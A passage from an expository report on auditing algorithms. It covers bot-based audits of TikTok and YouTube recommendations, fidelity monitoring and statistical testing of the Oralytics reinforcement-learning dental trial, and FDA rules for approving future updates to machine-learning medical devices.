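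Mosnar and colleagues also used hashtags to compare the content of feeds. The Jaccard similarity of two videos is the number of hashtags they share divided by the number of different hashtags they have between them, so two shared hashtags out of ten give 20%. The average similarity was only 10% between the feeds of two accounts with identical settings running side by side, and about 20% within a single account's feed. An auditor who hadn't measured this baseline might mistake an ordinary difference between two feeds for the effect of a like or a follow.

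The measured effect of location also depends on how strictly similarity is defined, and the same recordings can support either a very large effect or a moderate one. By Jaccard similarity, the feeds of most accounts outside the United States were roughly a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to each other. Mosnar and colleagues then used a looser measure, which counted two videos as fully similar if any hashtag of one matched or contained a hashtag of the other, as "cutecat" contains "cat". By this measure, American feeds were 80–90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most of the foreign ones.

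### Replaying a real person's history

A program that likes every video tagged "cat" does not behave much like a person. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict how a user with a given interest would react to each video, based on information such as its description and transcript. These predictions are still guesses about what a real user would do.

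Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used real viewing histories instead. They also wanted to find out what would have happened without the recommendations. If an account clicks only on recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos, the recommendations are not necessarily to blame, because a real person with the same history might have chosen equally or more partisan videos.

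The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was on record from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. For each one, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. The control account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three, the counterfactual bots, took their next 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations:

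- One always chose the top video in the sidebar.
- One chose at random from the top 30 in the sidebar.
- One chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

Each channel had a partisan score, with zero for the centre and positive numbers for the right. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos. The researchers subtracted each counterfactual bot's score from the control's. A positive difference means that the real person's choices were further to the right than the recommendations.

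On average the differences were positive, and they were larger for people who watched more far-right content. In a regression, the baseline difference was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video. Each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the difference for the top sidebar video, so 20 such videos would add about 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. Individual results varied widely, and the regressions explain only 3–7% of the variation. Another experiment with people who mostly watched far-left content gave similar results.

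Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect, and that people's own preferences largely determine what they watch. The experiment supports the first conclusion more directly than the second. The control account replays choices that a person made while YouTube was recommending videos to them, perhaps for years, so the experiment's measure of preference includes any effect those recommendations had on the person's tastes. The experiment can test whether someone with a given history would see more partisan videos if the recommender made their next 60 choices, but not whether the recommender helped create that history.

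A second experiment measured how long YouTube's recommendations continued to reflect old behaviour. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist viewer. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the accounts had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as quickly but the homepage took longer. Auditing only the sidebar would therefore have suggested a faster change than auditing only the homepage.

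Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they acknowledge that YouTube might respond differently to viewing at normal speed. They also point out that YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019. Testing earlier claims that the algorithm radicalised users would require the old version of YouTube, which outsiders cannot recreate.

### Reversing a misinformation bubble

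Tomlein and colleagues had already studied such a switch in March 2021, with conspiracy theories instead of partisan news. Earlier audits had examined how users get into a filter bubble, a state in which personalisation shows them mostly content that agrees with what they have already watched. Tomlein and colleagues also tested whether users could get out by changing what they watched.

The audit covered five conspiracy theories, with ten accounts for each. Each account watched 40 videos promoting its theory, then 40 debunking it, and ran five searches after every second video. Five annotators classified 2,914 of the videos that appeared. The score for a list of recommendations is the average of its labels, with 1 for a promoting video, −1 for a debunking one and 0 for the rest. For example, a list in which 43% of the videos promote a theory and 1% debunk it scores 0.42.

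| Topic | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

The first 40 videos produced a statistically significant bubble only for 9/11 and vaccines. For 9/11, the share of promoting videos rose from 14% to 43%, then returned to 13% after the debunking videos. For vaccines, promoting videos rose from 2% to 13% and then disappeared, while debunking videos reached 37%. Scores improved significantly during the debunking phase for every topic except the moon landing, where the first phase had already moved the score in the unexpected direction. Search results did not form a bubble.

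This is good evidence that a viewer could reverse the effect in 2021, at least by watching 40 debunking videos in a row. However, the audit had no parallel accounts that kept watching conspiracy videos, so the improvement could partly reflect other changes during a run, which took five days on average. Few real viewers of conspiracy videos would also follow this schedule.

Tomlein and colleagues also repeated part of a 2019 audit by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, using the same topics and scores. They expected less misinformation because YouTube had since announced measures against conspiracy theories, but they found no significant difference overall. Recommendations about the moon landing improved, with the share of debunking videos rising from 23% to 40%. Recommendations about vaccines got worse, as the share of debunking videos fell from 29% to 9% and the share of videos promoting misinformation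 rose from 1% to 8%.

These comparisons describe what a viewer would have encountered, but they can't establish whether YouTube's measures worked, because the available videos also changed. The pandemic had produced many new videos about vaccines. One busy channel affected the flat-earth results, and a Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title appeared among the chemtrail results. If conspiracy theorists uploaded twice as many videos, a better algorithm might produce the same score as before.

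### Trying to repeat the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier audits of TikTok, one published by Boeker and Urman in 2022 and the other by Vombatkere and colleagues in 2024. The attempt took about nine person-months over five months. The code from the first study was incomplete, and the link to the code from the second no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. Boeker and Urman's accounts had also followed a sports event that was long over.

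TikTok had changed as well. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the old scripts could handle neither. TikTok's web page structure changed several times during the new study. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts so quickly in Italy that the researchers had to give up there.

In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest influence on the feed. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced it most, and that watching a video influenced it about as much as liking it. They had also found little additional effect from watching more than 75% of a video, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found a strong effect when an account watched a video four times. But the share of videos that matched the accounts' set interests, about 36%, was consistent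 with the 30–50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

Mosnar and colleagues conclude that such findings often hold only in the short term, but their checks suggest another explanation for the most striking reversal. They used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. If TikTok ignored follows made on its website, following would look weak in this audit even if the algorithm had not changed since 2022.

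The difference in results on watching time is also hard to interpret. In at least one of the earlier designs, accounts spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the others, which may have distorted the original result. The replication shows convincingly that the earlier audits were hard to repeat. It is weaker evidence that their findings were once true and later stopped being true, because the algorithm, the videos and the method had all changed.

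Releasing the code and the recorded videos would remove only some of this uncertainty. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what automated accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what researchers could retrieve months later through the platforms' official data services. By then, some posts were unavailable because they had been deleted or moderated, or because account settings had changed. Researchers can also lose access. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube's data service once supported many of these audits but no longer offers the necessary functions.

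### Twenty-seven weeks of TikTok before an election

The strongest recent feed audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), avoids several of these problems by repeating the same experiment every week. The team describes the practical side of the audit in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

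From late April to early November 2024, the team started 21 new accounts each week on real phones, with locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, which the team had matched by number of followers and likes. It then spent six days watching whatever appeared in the For You feed. After each experiment, the team reset the phone to its factory settings. The team used the phone app and relied on watching instead of likes, which also avoided the gap that Mosnar and colleagues later found in the website's records.

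The accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. Three language models classified the political content, and the team checked their labels against human annotators' labels. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

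The team tested whether the skew could be explained by Republican videos being more popular, since a feed that promoted popular videos would then favour them without any political bias. They built 48 statistical models to predict how much skew likes, comments, shares and follower counts would produce. The observed skew was substantially larger than every model predicted.

This makes popularity alone an unlikely explanation, but there are other possibilities. The Republican channels used for training more often belonged to independent creators, while the Democratic ones more often belonged to officeholders. If TikTok's algorithm matches viewers with independent creators more easily, Republican accounts would be shown more videos like those they had watched, regardless of the videos' politics. The team mentions this imbalance as a limitation and does not claim that TikTok intended the skew.

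Only 323 of the 567 attempted experiments met the team's quality standard. Some failed because a phone lost its connection, and others because TikTok identified the account as a bot. The Texas phones were offline for weeks in late July and August, so the results describe that part of the campaign less well. The results also apply only to the first days of using an account, since no account ran long enough to show the effects of months of use.

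Because the team repeated the test every week, the finding does not depend on one unusual day or one version of the algorithm. It applies only up to the last week of testing, because TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11 and the team could not continue. The paper appeared in May 2026, 18 months after the last recording.

### What access to the code would add

The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey recommends code audits mainly for learning what a system's designers intended and what objective it optimises. It warns that a large platform's code is enormous, that individual engineers rarely understand all of it, and that its effects are hard to see by reading it. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (Krueger, 2022), a summary of the survey, adds that developers seldom write misbehaviour into the code. In the TikTok case,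 an inspector reading the code might find a rule that favoured one party, if there was one, but a preference learned from users would be in the trained parameters.

Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code in March 2023 but withheld the training data, the parameters of the trained models and the code for advertisements. Readers could study how the system gathered and ranked posts, but they could not use an account's history to calculate which posts it would receive, so they could not compare the release with the live feed post by post. Published code also does not prove that the company's servers run the same version. An outside audit with automated accounts tests the version in use but cannot identify the reason for what it finds.

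Tomlein and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube's algorithm or its supply of videos had changed since 2019. If YouTube had kept the old model and the data it needs, an auditor with enough access inside the company could run that model on the new videos and compare its recommendations with those of the current model. This would distinguish between the two explanations.

Under Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and must explain if it could not examine something or reach an opinion. The Act covers many duties besides recommendations, and it does not require the auditor to run automated accounts or replay old models. An audit could therefore satisfy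 the law by checking documents and internal controls without measuring what any particular kind of user sees.

Most platforms' terms of service prohibit automated accounts, but Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the Act permits outside researchers to use them to study systemic risks. Even if they are right, a platform's bot detection could still close the accounts. They propose that platforms exempt legitimate audits from their bans on automated accounts. But an exemption could let a platform recognise an auditor's accounts and show them a different feed.

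## A learning algorithm monitored during a clinical trial

Researchers who run a learning algorithm in a clinical trial can write down its rules beforehand and save every decision it makes, while an outside auditor of a social media feed has to work out what the algorithm did from what appears on a screen. One such trial, Oralytics, tested an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. The researchers published the algorithm's design, the faults that occurred while it ran and a test of whether it had learned anything. The code is available on a University of Michigan website.

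### Two decisions a day

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. The algorithm made 140 decisions per participant, two a day before their usual brushing times, about whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or the chance of a gift.

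Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the design document, score each brushing session as

min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. In the trial, the score was zero at 48% of decision times.

The reward is this score minus a penalty, which applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt. The penalty rises if the participant has received many prompts in the past week, and it includes an extra amount if that person was already brushing well. It represents the risk that people who receive too many prompts will start to ignore them.

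The algorithm uses the time of day, the participant's brushing and prompts over the past week, and whether the participant opened the app the day before to estimate the advantage of a prompt. This advantage is the expected reward with a prompt minus the expected reward without one. The algorithm then applies a form of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each action with a probability equal to the estimated probability that it is the better one. For example, if the estimated advantage is 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, ordinary Thompson sampling sends a prompt with probability 0.69. Oralytics used a smoother formula and kept every probability within fixed limits above 0 and below 1. As a result, participants in any situation sometimes received a prompt and sometimes didn't, and later analysis depends on this variation.

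Every Sunday at 4:04 a.m., the algorithm updated one shared model with the data from all participants so far. Until the first update after the 15th participant started, the algorithm based its decisions on a prior, a set of initial estimates drawn from a small pilot and expert judgement. In the prior, the estimated advantage of a prompt was 53 seconds for people who had opened the app the day before and zero for everyone else.

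### A fixed learning rule and a changing policy

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance, including any algorithm that forms part of the treatment. If developers changed the reward during the trial because the results looked poor, other scientists could not tell which treatment had been tested or repeat the trial. The Oralytics team therefore fixed the reward, the prior, the update times and the limits on probabilities before the main trial.

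The policy had to be free to change because learning from participants was part of the treatment. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, point out that health services would adopt such an app together with its algorithm. A trial of one frozen policy would therefore have tested a different treatment from the one health services would adopt.

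Fixing the rule early meant choosing it with little evidence. The team compared candidate algorithms in a simulation based on 31 people who had received no prompts, so it had to assume how prompts would affect them. The team chose to learn a single policy from everyone's data instead of a separate policy for each person. After the trial, it compared the two approaches again in a simulation based on the participants' own data. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 with separate ones. Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing was worth it, but a difference of 0.3 seconds has no practical value. The result is better read as evidence that sharing did no harm on average.

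### Classes of fault and fallback rules

A fixed rule is only useful if the software follows it. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, define algorithm fidelity as the algorithm's responsibility to protect participants and to keep the data usable for later analysis. They sort faults into three classes:

| Class | What the fault damages | Example of a check | Response |
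|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the scientific value of the data | Has the algorithm chosen too many or too few prompts for someone? Did the database save its values? | Immediate email and urgent repair |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or personalise | Did the sensor data arrive, and can the program read them? | Immediate email and less urgent repair |
| Green | Later analysis, if nobody documents the fault | Did each update and each request between programs succeed? | A record for the analysts |

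The team also specified in advance what the software would do when something failed. Each morning, the algorithm produced a schedule for the next 70 days, and a phone that did not receive the new schedule continued with the old one. The first day's decisions used current information. Those for the rest of the first two weeks used the latest brushing average and assumed that the participant had not opened the app. After that, the schedule sent prompts with probability 0.5. If the algorithm could not produce a schedule, the software also sent prompts with probability 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, the software stored them but left them out of the algorithm's updates.

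A phone downloaded its new schedule only when the participant opened the app. Someone who had not opened it for ten days received prompts from a policy at least one update old, so a snapshot of the server's policy would not have described that person's treatment.

### What went wrong

The software's checks found that the algorithm was not receiving one participant's app data. As more people joined the trial, the algorithm's requests for data had exceeded the per-minute limit of another program, the main controller, which then returned empty responses. This was a yellow fault, and the engineers fixed it by making the requests more efficient.

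Clinic staff discovered another fault when their dashboard showed that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The main controller had stopped waiting before the algorithm finished everyone's schedules, and had sent blank ones to some phones. The engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. Trella and colleagues class it as green because the algorithm itself was working properly. But participants with blank schedules got no prompts, which is one of the harms the red class is supposed to cover. The fault could also have corrupted the transcript, since the algorithm's database would contain decisions to send prompts that never reached a phone. The team therefore recorded which participants and decision times the fault had affected.

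Checking every formula in the protocol would not have revealed the request limit or the short waiting time. A small test of the running code would probably have missed the request limit too, because it caused problems only as enrolment grew.

The deployment paper lists seven faults that affected the algorithm's service between October 2023 and February 2024. (It dates some of them to late 2024, after the trial had ended, which must be a misprint.) Two outages of two days each affected 23 and 24 participants, whose phones used earlier schedules. Three database failures led to random schedules for seven participants in total. App data also went missing twice, for one participant each time, once for six days and once for two. Together these faults affected 109 participant-days out of about 5,530, or 2%. Without prepared fallbacks, the engineers would have had to improvise changes to a registered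 treatment.

Trella and colleagues reported in their monitoring paper that the algorithm had caused no red faults as of spring 2024. According to the deployment paper, however, the data of seven participants were unusable because an engineering problem had caused them to be saved incorrectly. Losing 9% of the participants from the analysis seriously damages a trial's scientific value, whichever component caused the loss. A fault category limited to problems caused by the algorithm can therefore make a system seem to have worked better than it did.

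### Personalisation or luck

Even software that runs correctly may learn nothing useful. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this with data from HeartSteps, an earlier trial that encouraged 91 people with high blood pressure to be more active. Five times a day, the trial's algorithm decided whether to send an activity suggestion, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. It learned separately for each person, and its reward was based on the number of steps they took in the next 30 minutes.

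For one participant, the forecast advantage of a suggestion stayed above zero after the first few days. Each forecast builds on the same data as the previous one, so a lucky start can keep forecasts positive for weeks even if suggestions don't help the person.

Suppose suggestions have no effect at all, and each day provides one noisy comparison that is equally likely to favour sending or not sending. The forecast is the average of the comparisons so far. By a result in probability theory called the arcsine law, the chance that this average is positive at most 10% of the time in a long trial is

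(2/π) × arcsin(√0.1) ≈ 0.20.

It is equally likely to be positive at least 90% of the time. About 40% of participants, or about 25 in a group of 63, would therefore have forecasts that almost always pointed in one direction, even though there was nothing to learn.

The real algorithm is more complicated, so Ghosh and colleagues used simulation to find out what chance would produce:

1. They gave each participant a score, the share of the time that the forecast was positive, and flagged scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.
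2. They fitted a model of each participant's steps to the trial data.
3. They set the effect of a suggestion in that model to zero and left the rest unchanged, including the day-to-day variation that the model could not explain.
4. They reran the learning algorithm 500 times for each participant, with new random choices each time, and compared the scores with those in the real trial.

To test whether the algorithm had learned to respond to one feature, such as location, they removed only that feature's influence on the effect of a suggestion. They then counted the participants for whom the feature almost always shifted the forecast in the same direction.

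| Pattern in the forecasts | Participants in the real trial | Result in 500 simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always positive or almost never positive | 18 of 63 | About 20% had as many or more |
| Almost always positive | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Almost never positive | 1 of 63 | All had more |
| Depends on how variable the person's recent step counts were | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
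| Depends on whether the person was at home or work | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
| Depends on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | Typically more |

Chance could easily explain the combined count of 18, because the simulated trials often produced forecasts that were almost never positive. But the 17 participants with consistently positive forecasts, counted separately, were far more than chance would explain. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the 18 flagged participants individually. For 13 of them, chance rarely produced a score as extreme as the real one. The other five scores may have been due to chance.

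The result for app use gave the designers, who had expected this feature to matter, a reason to redefine it. Ghosh and colleagues present the method as exploratory. It depends on the fitted model of people's steps, which assumes that the effect of a suggestion doesn't change over time. It tests whether the forecasts reflect something real, so it can't show how much more people walked because of the algorithm.

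The test is also limited because its simulations reran the algorithm as its designers intended. In the trial, some sensor data arrived late, so the software updated with estimated values, and the formula for the probabilities changed partway through for a few participants. An exact rerun would need fidelity monitoring to record all such departures.

Trella and colleagues applied the same idea to Oralytics, again with 500 simulated trials, for 16 combinations of the algorithm's inputs. In one combination, the participant had brushed poorly, had received prompts 20% of the time and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helped in this situation, and the simulations suggested that the effect was real. For a similar participant in the morning who had received prompts 45% of the time, the predicted benefit of a prompt also rose during the trial, but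 it rose about as much in simulations where prompts had no effect. The comparison relies on plots, and one of the 16 combinations might look unusual by chance.

The algorithm also learned not to send a morning prompt to people who already brushed well, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app the day before. The prior had favoured prompts for people who opened the app, so the data overturned an initial assumption. This result doesn't necessarily mean that prompts made anyone brush worse, because the reward also subtracts a penalty for sending a prompt.

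### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

A trial also has to estimate how well the treatment worked and how uncertain that estimate is. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval assumes that participants' results are independent. A shared policy makes them dependent, because a few lucky responses in September can change the prompts that everyone receives in October.

Even weak dependence between participants can make a confidence interval too narrow. If the results of 72 participants have a correlation of only 0.02 with each other, the variance of their average is 1 + 71 × 0.02 = 2.42 times what the usual formula gives. A 95% interval from that formula should be about 1.56 times as wide, and it contains the true value only about 79% of the time. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) show in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* that standard methods can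 underestimate variance in this way. They derive a correction, the adaptive sandwich estimator, that accounts for the effect of earlier participants' data on later decisions.

Changing probabilities also distort simple comparisons, for example when most prompts go to people who brush badly. Analysts can correct for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of its recorded action probability, as in the regret audit of pricing programs. With the HeartSteps limits, no weight would exceed 1/0.2 = 5, so a few rare decisions could not dominate the result. Estimates from adaptive data may also not follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals depend on. *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2023) attributes this to giving all observations equal weight, and several methods use the recorded probabilities to choose better weights.

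Weighting cannot correct for every trial design. Suppose prompts have no average effect in the first week of a trial, so their estimated advantage is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below zero. An algorithm then sends prompts with probability 0.8 if the estimate is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. In the second week, each prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing. Average brushing rises by 8 seconds in half of such trials and by 2 seconds in the other half, and this difference would remain even if each trial enrolled a million people. Zhang, Closser and colleagues prove that with some common algorithms, the estimated effect of a treatment can even be positive in a fixed fraction of repeated trials and negative in another fixed fraction, however large the trials are.

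Thompson sampling has the same weakness. When the true advantage is zero, the estimate approaches zero as data accumulate, but its uncertainty shrinks equally fast, so the probability of sending a prompt keeps varying from trial to trial. The smoother formula in Oralytics addresses this by giving similar probabilities to advantages just above and just below zero. In the example, both kinds of trial would then send prompts with a probability near 0.5 and gain about 5 seconds. The team had to build in this protection before the trial because it could not be added afterwards by analyzing the records.

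*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of these statistical problems, reports that valid methods exist for some smooth policies but calls a general solution an open challenge.

The tests from the first Oralytics trial apply to an algorithm that the team has since begun to redesign. The published version of the deployment paper (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes a second phase as planned for spring 2025. The team intended to randomly assign people to standard dental care with or without the app and its revised algorithm, and compare their dental health at the end. This would test whether the whole treatment works better than standard care alone, which the first trial could not do because every participant had the app.

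## Approving a system together with its future changes in US and EU law

The dental researchers fixed their learning rule before the Oralytics trial because the rule was part of the treatment they were testing. A company that sells medical software faces a similar problem for as long as the product is on the market, because a regulator authorises one version and the company later wants to retrain it on new data. Both US and EU law now let a company describe some changes in advance so that it doesn't need a new assessment for each one.

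### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked. A manufacturer could retrain one and release a new version, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally required another application.

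The FDA proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in their first application. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), they would submit one document on the types of change they planned and another on how they would keep the device safe and effective. Congress wrote this idea into law in December 2022. Under that law, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared.

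The FDA calls this document a predetermined change control plan. It published final guidance on such plans in December 2024 and the current edition in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the current edition also covers which changes still require a new application. The guidance is not legally binding, and the plans are optional.

FDA's guidance now distinguishes less sharply between locked and adaptive devices than the agency did in 2019. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a range from "primarily 'locked'" devices that change once a year or less to devices that change continuously as they receive new data.

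Not every retrained device learns from its own effects. A program that reads X-rays, for example, may be retrained on images from hospitals that have never used it. But when a program that monitors intensive-care patients sounds an alarm and a nurse treats the patient in time, the patient never deteriorates, so the alarm may look false in the record. If the manufacturer retrains the program on such records, it may learn not to sound the alarm for the patients it helped most. The FDA asks manufacturers a related question: are mistakes in the record of a patient's true condition independent of the device's mistakes?

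### The three parts of a plan

The current edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition explains each part in detail.

The description of modifications lists each change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients for whom there used to be little data. The device must keep its intended use.

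The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. Developers must not have access to the test data while building the model. The manufacturer also specifies the pass marks in advance, and commits that if a change fails and it cannot resolve the failure, it will record the failure and not release the change.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what happens if the manufacturer makes them all. For instance, a program might work acceptably with either a new camera or a retrained model but perform badly with both.

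When the FDA authorises such a plan, it has reviewed a specification for future versions but has not seen the versions themselves. The manufacturer runs the later tests and keeps the results in its own quality records. If it later applies to make a change outside the plan, it summarises the changes it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

### A patient monitor and its pass mark

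The FDA had authorised at least one plan well before it issued this guidance. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA noted in its 2021 action plan that the manufacturer had included a plan for future modifications. The guidance illustrates the method with hypothetical devices.

One of these is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan limits how far the monitor's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, may fall below the original device's level.

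The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but invented ones show how the test works. Let the original sensitivity be 90% and the margin 2 percentage points, so the new version must have a sensitivity above 88%. The retrained monitor detects 895 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89.5%. That looks good enough, but 1,000 episodes leave some uncertainty. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

0.895 − 1.645 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.879,

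which is just under 88%, so the new version fails. With 2,000 episodes and the same detection rate, the lower end would be 88.4%, and it would pass. (The calculation treats the original 90% as exact.) The protocol therefore has to fix the method of analysis and the amount of data as well as the margin.

Suppose instead that the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan does not mention it or include a method for testing it. The FDA would require a new application, even though the change looks like an improvement.

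### Automatic updates and updates for one hospital

A manufacturer's plan must state whether people or software will make each change. The FDA calls it "continuous learning" when software does so automatically. The agency is willing to consider such plans, but says that automatic updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what an update can change. Such a boundary resembles the 30% rule in the shop example. If the software can never set a ventilator outside a fixed range, a reviewer can confirm this before any learning begins.

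It is unclear whether any authorised device learns in this way. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), an official confirmed that the guidance covers continuously learning devices and strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying. None of the officials named one that had been authorised. In all of the guidance's retraining examples, the manufacturer tests a new version before releasing it, so the device effectively stays the same between releases.

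A plan must also state whether every device will receive the same update. If not, the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify the difference, and the instructions for users should match the version at their site. The FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the hospitals where it applies.

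Local updates are harder to test because each hospital has fewer patients. A hospital with its own version of the intensive-care monitor might have only 100 unstable episodes on record. If that version detected 90 of them, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 85%, so it would fail a test against an 88% threshold even if it were exactly as good as the original. The manufacturer could pool data from several hospitals, but the pooled result might hide a version that works badly at one of them. Wider margins would let local versions pass but would also allow larger losses in performance.

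### Changes that need a new application

Under an authorised plan, the manufacturer can go ahead with a change if the plan lists it and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules determine whether the change needs a new application. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, the change will probably need a new application.

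A departure from the plan can look minor and still require a new application. In another version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software as planned but has to use a different standard for what counts as a correct setting. The FDA would require one here because the pass marks no longer measure what it reviewed. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without permission risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

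If an update fails its test, the protocol lets the manufacturer investigate the cause and test the update again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is sensible when, say, someone loaded the wrong images. But if a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a second test on fresh data raises that chance to almost 10%. The manufacturer itself judges whether a retest is justified, so an auditor would need the record of failed tests as well as successful ones.

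### Bio-creep

A series of updates can make a device worse even if each one passes its test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They called it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Regulators may approve a drug because it is not much worse than the existing treatment. If researchers then compare each new drug with the one approved before it, each can be slightly worse than the last.

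If each update is allowed to be 0.02 less accurate than its predecessor, ten updates can lower accuracy by 0.20, even if every test result is correct. Harmful updates can also pass by mistake. If a manufacturer proposes 20 harmful updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The choice of comparison largely determines how much the first kind of decline can cost. Suppose a program starts with an accuracy of 0.90, three good updates raise it to 0.96, and the next seven are each as bad as the rules allow. Tests make no mistakes, and the margin is always 0.02:

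| Each update must be at most 0.02 worse than | Accuracy after ten updates |
|---|---|
| The previous version | 0.82 |
| The original version | 0.88 |
| Both the previous and the original version | 0.88 |
| The best version so far | 0.94 |

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the previous version. This prevents a long decline below the original and a sudden drop from 0.96 to 0.88, but the program could still lose its earlier gains in four small steps. A manufacturer could protect those gains by also testing each new version against the best one so far.

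US law applies a similar safeguard when manufacturers compare a new device with an existing one. Many manufacturers enter the market by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

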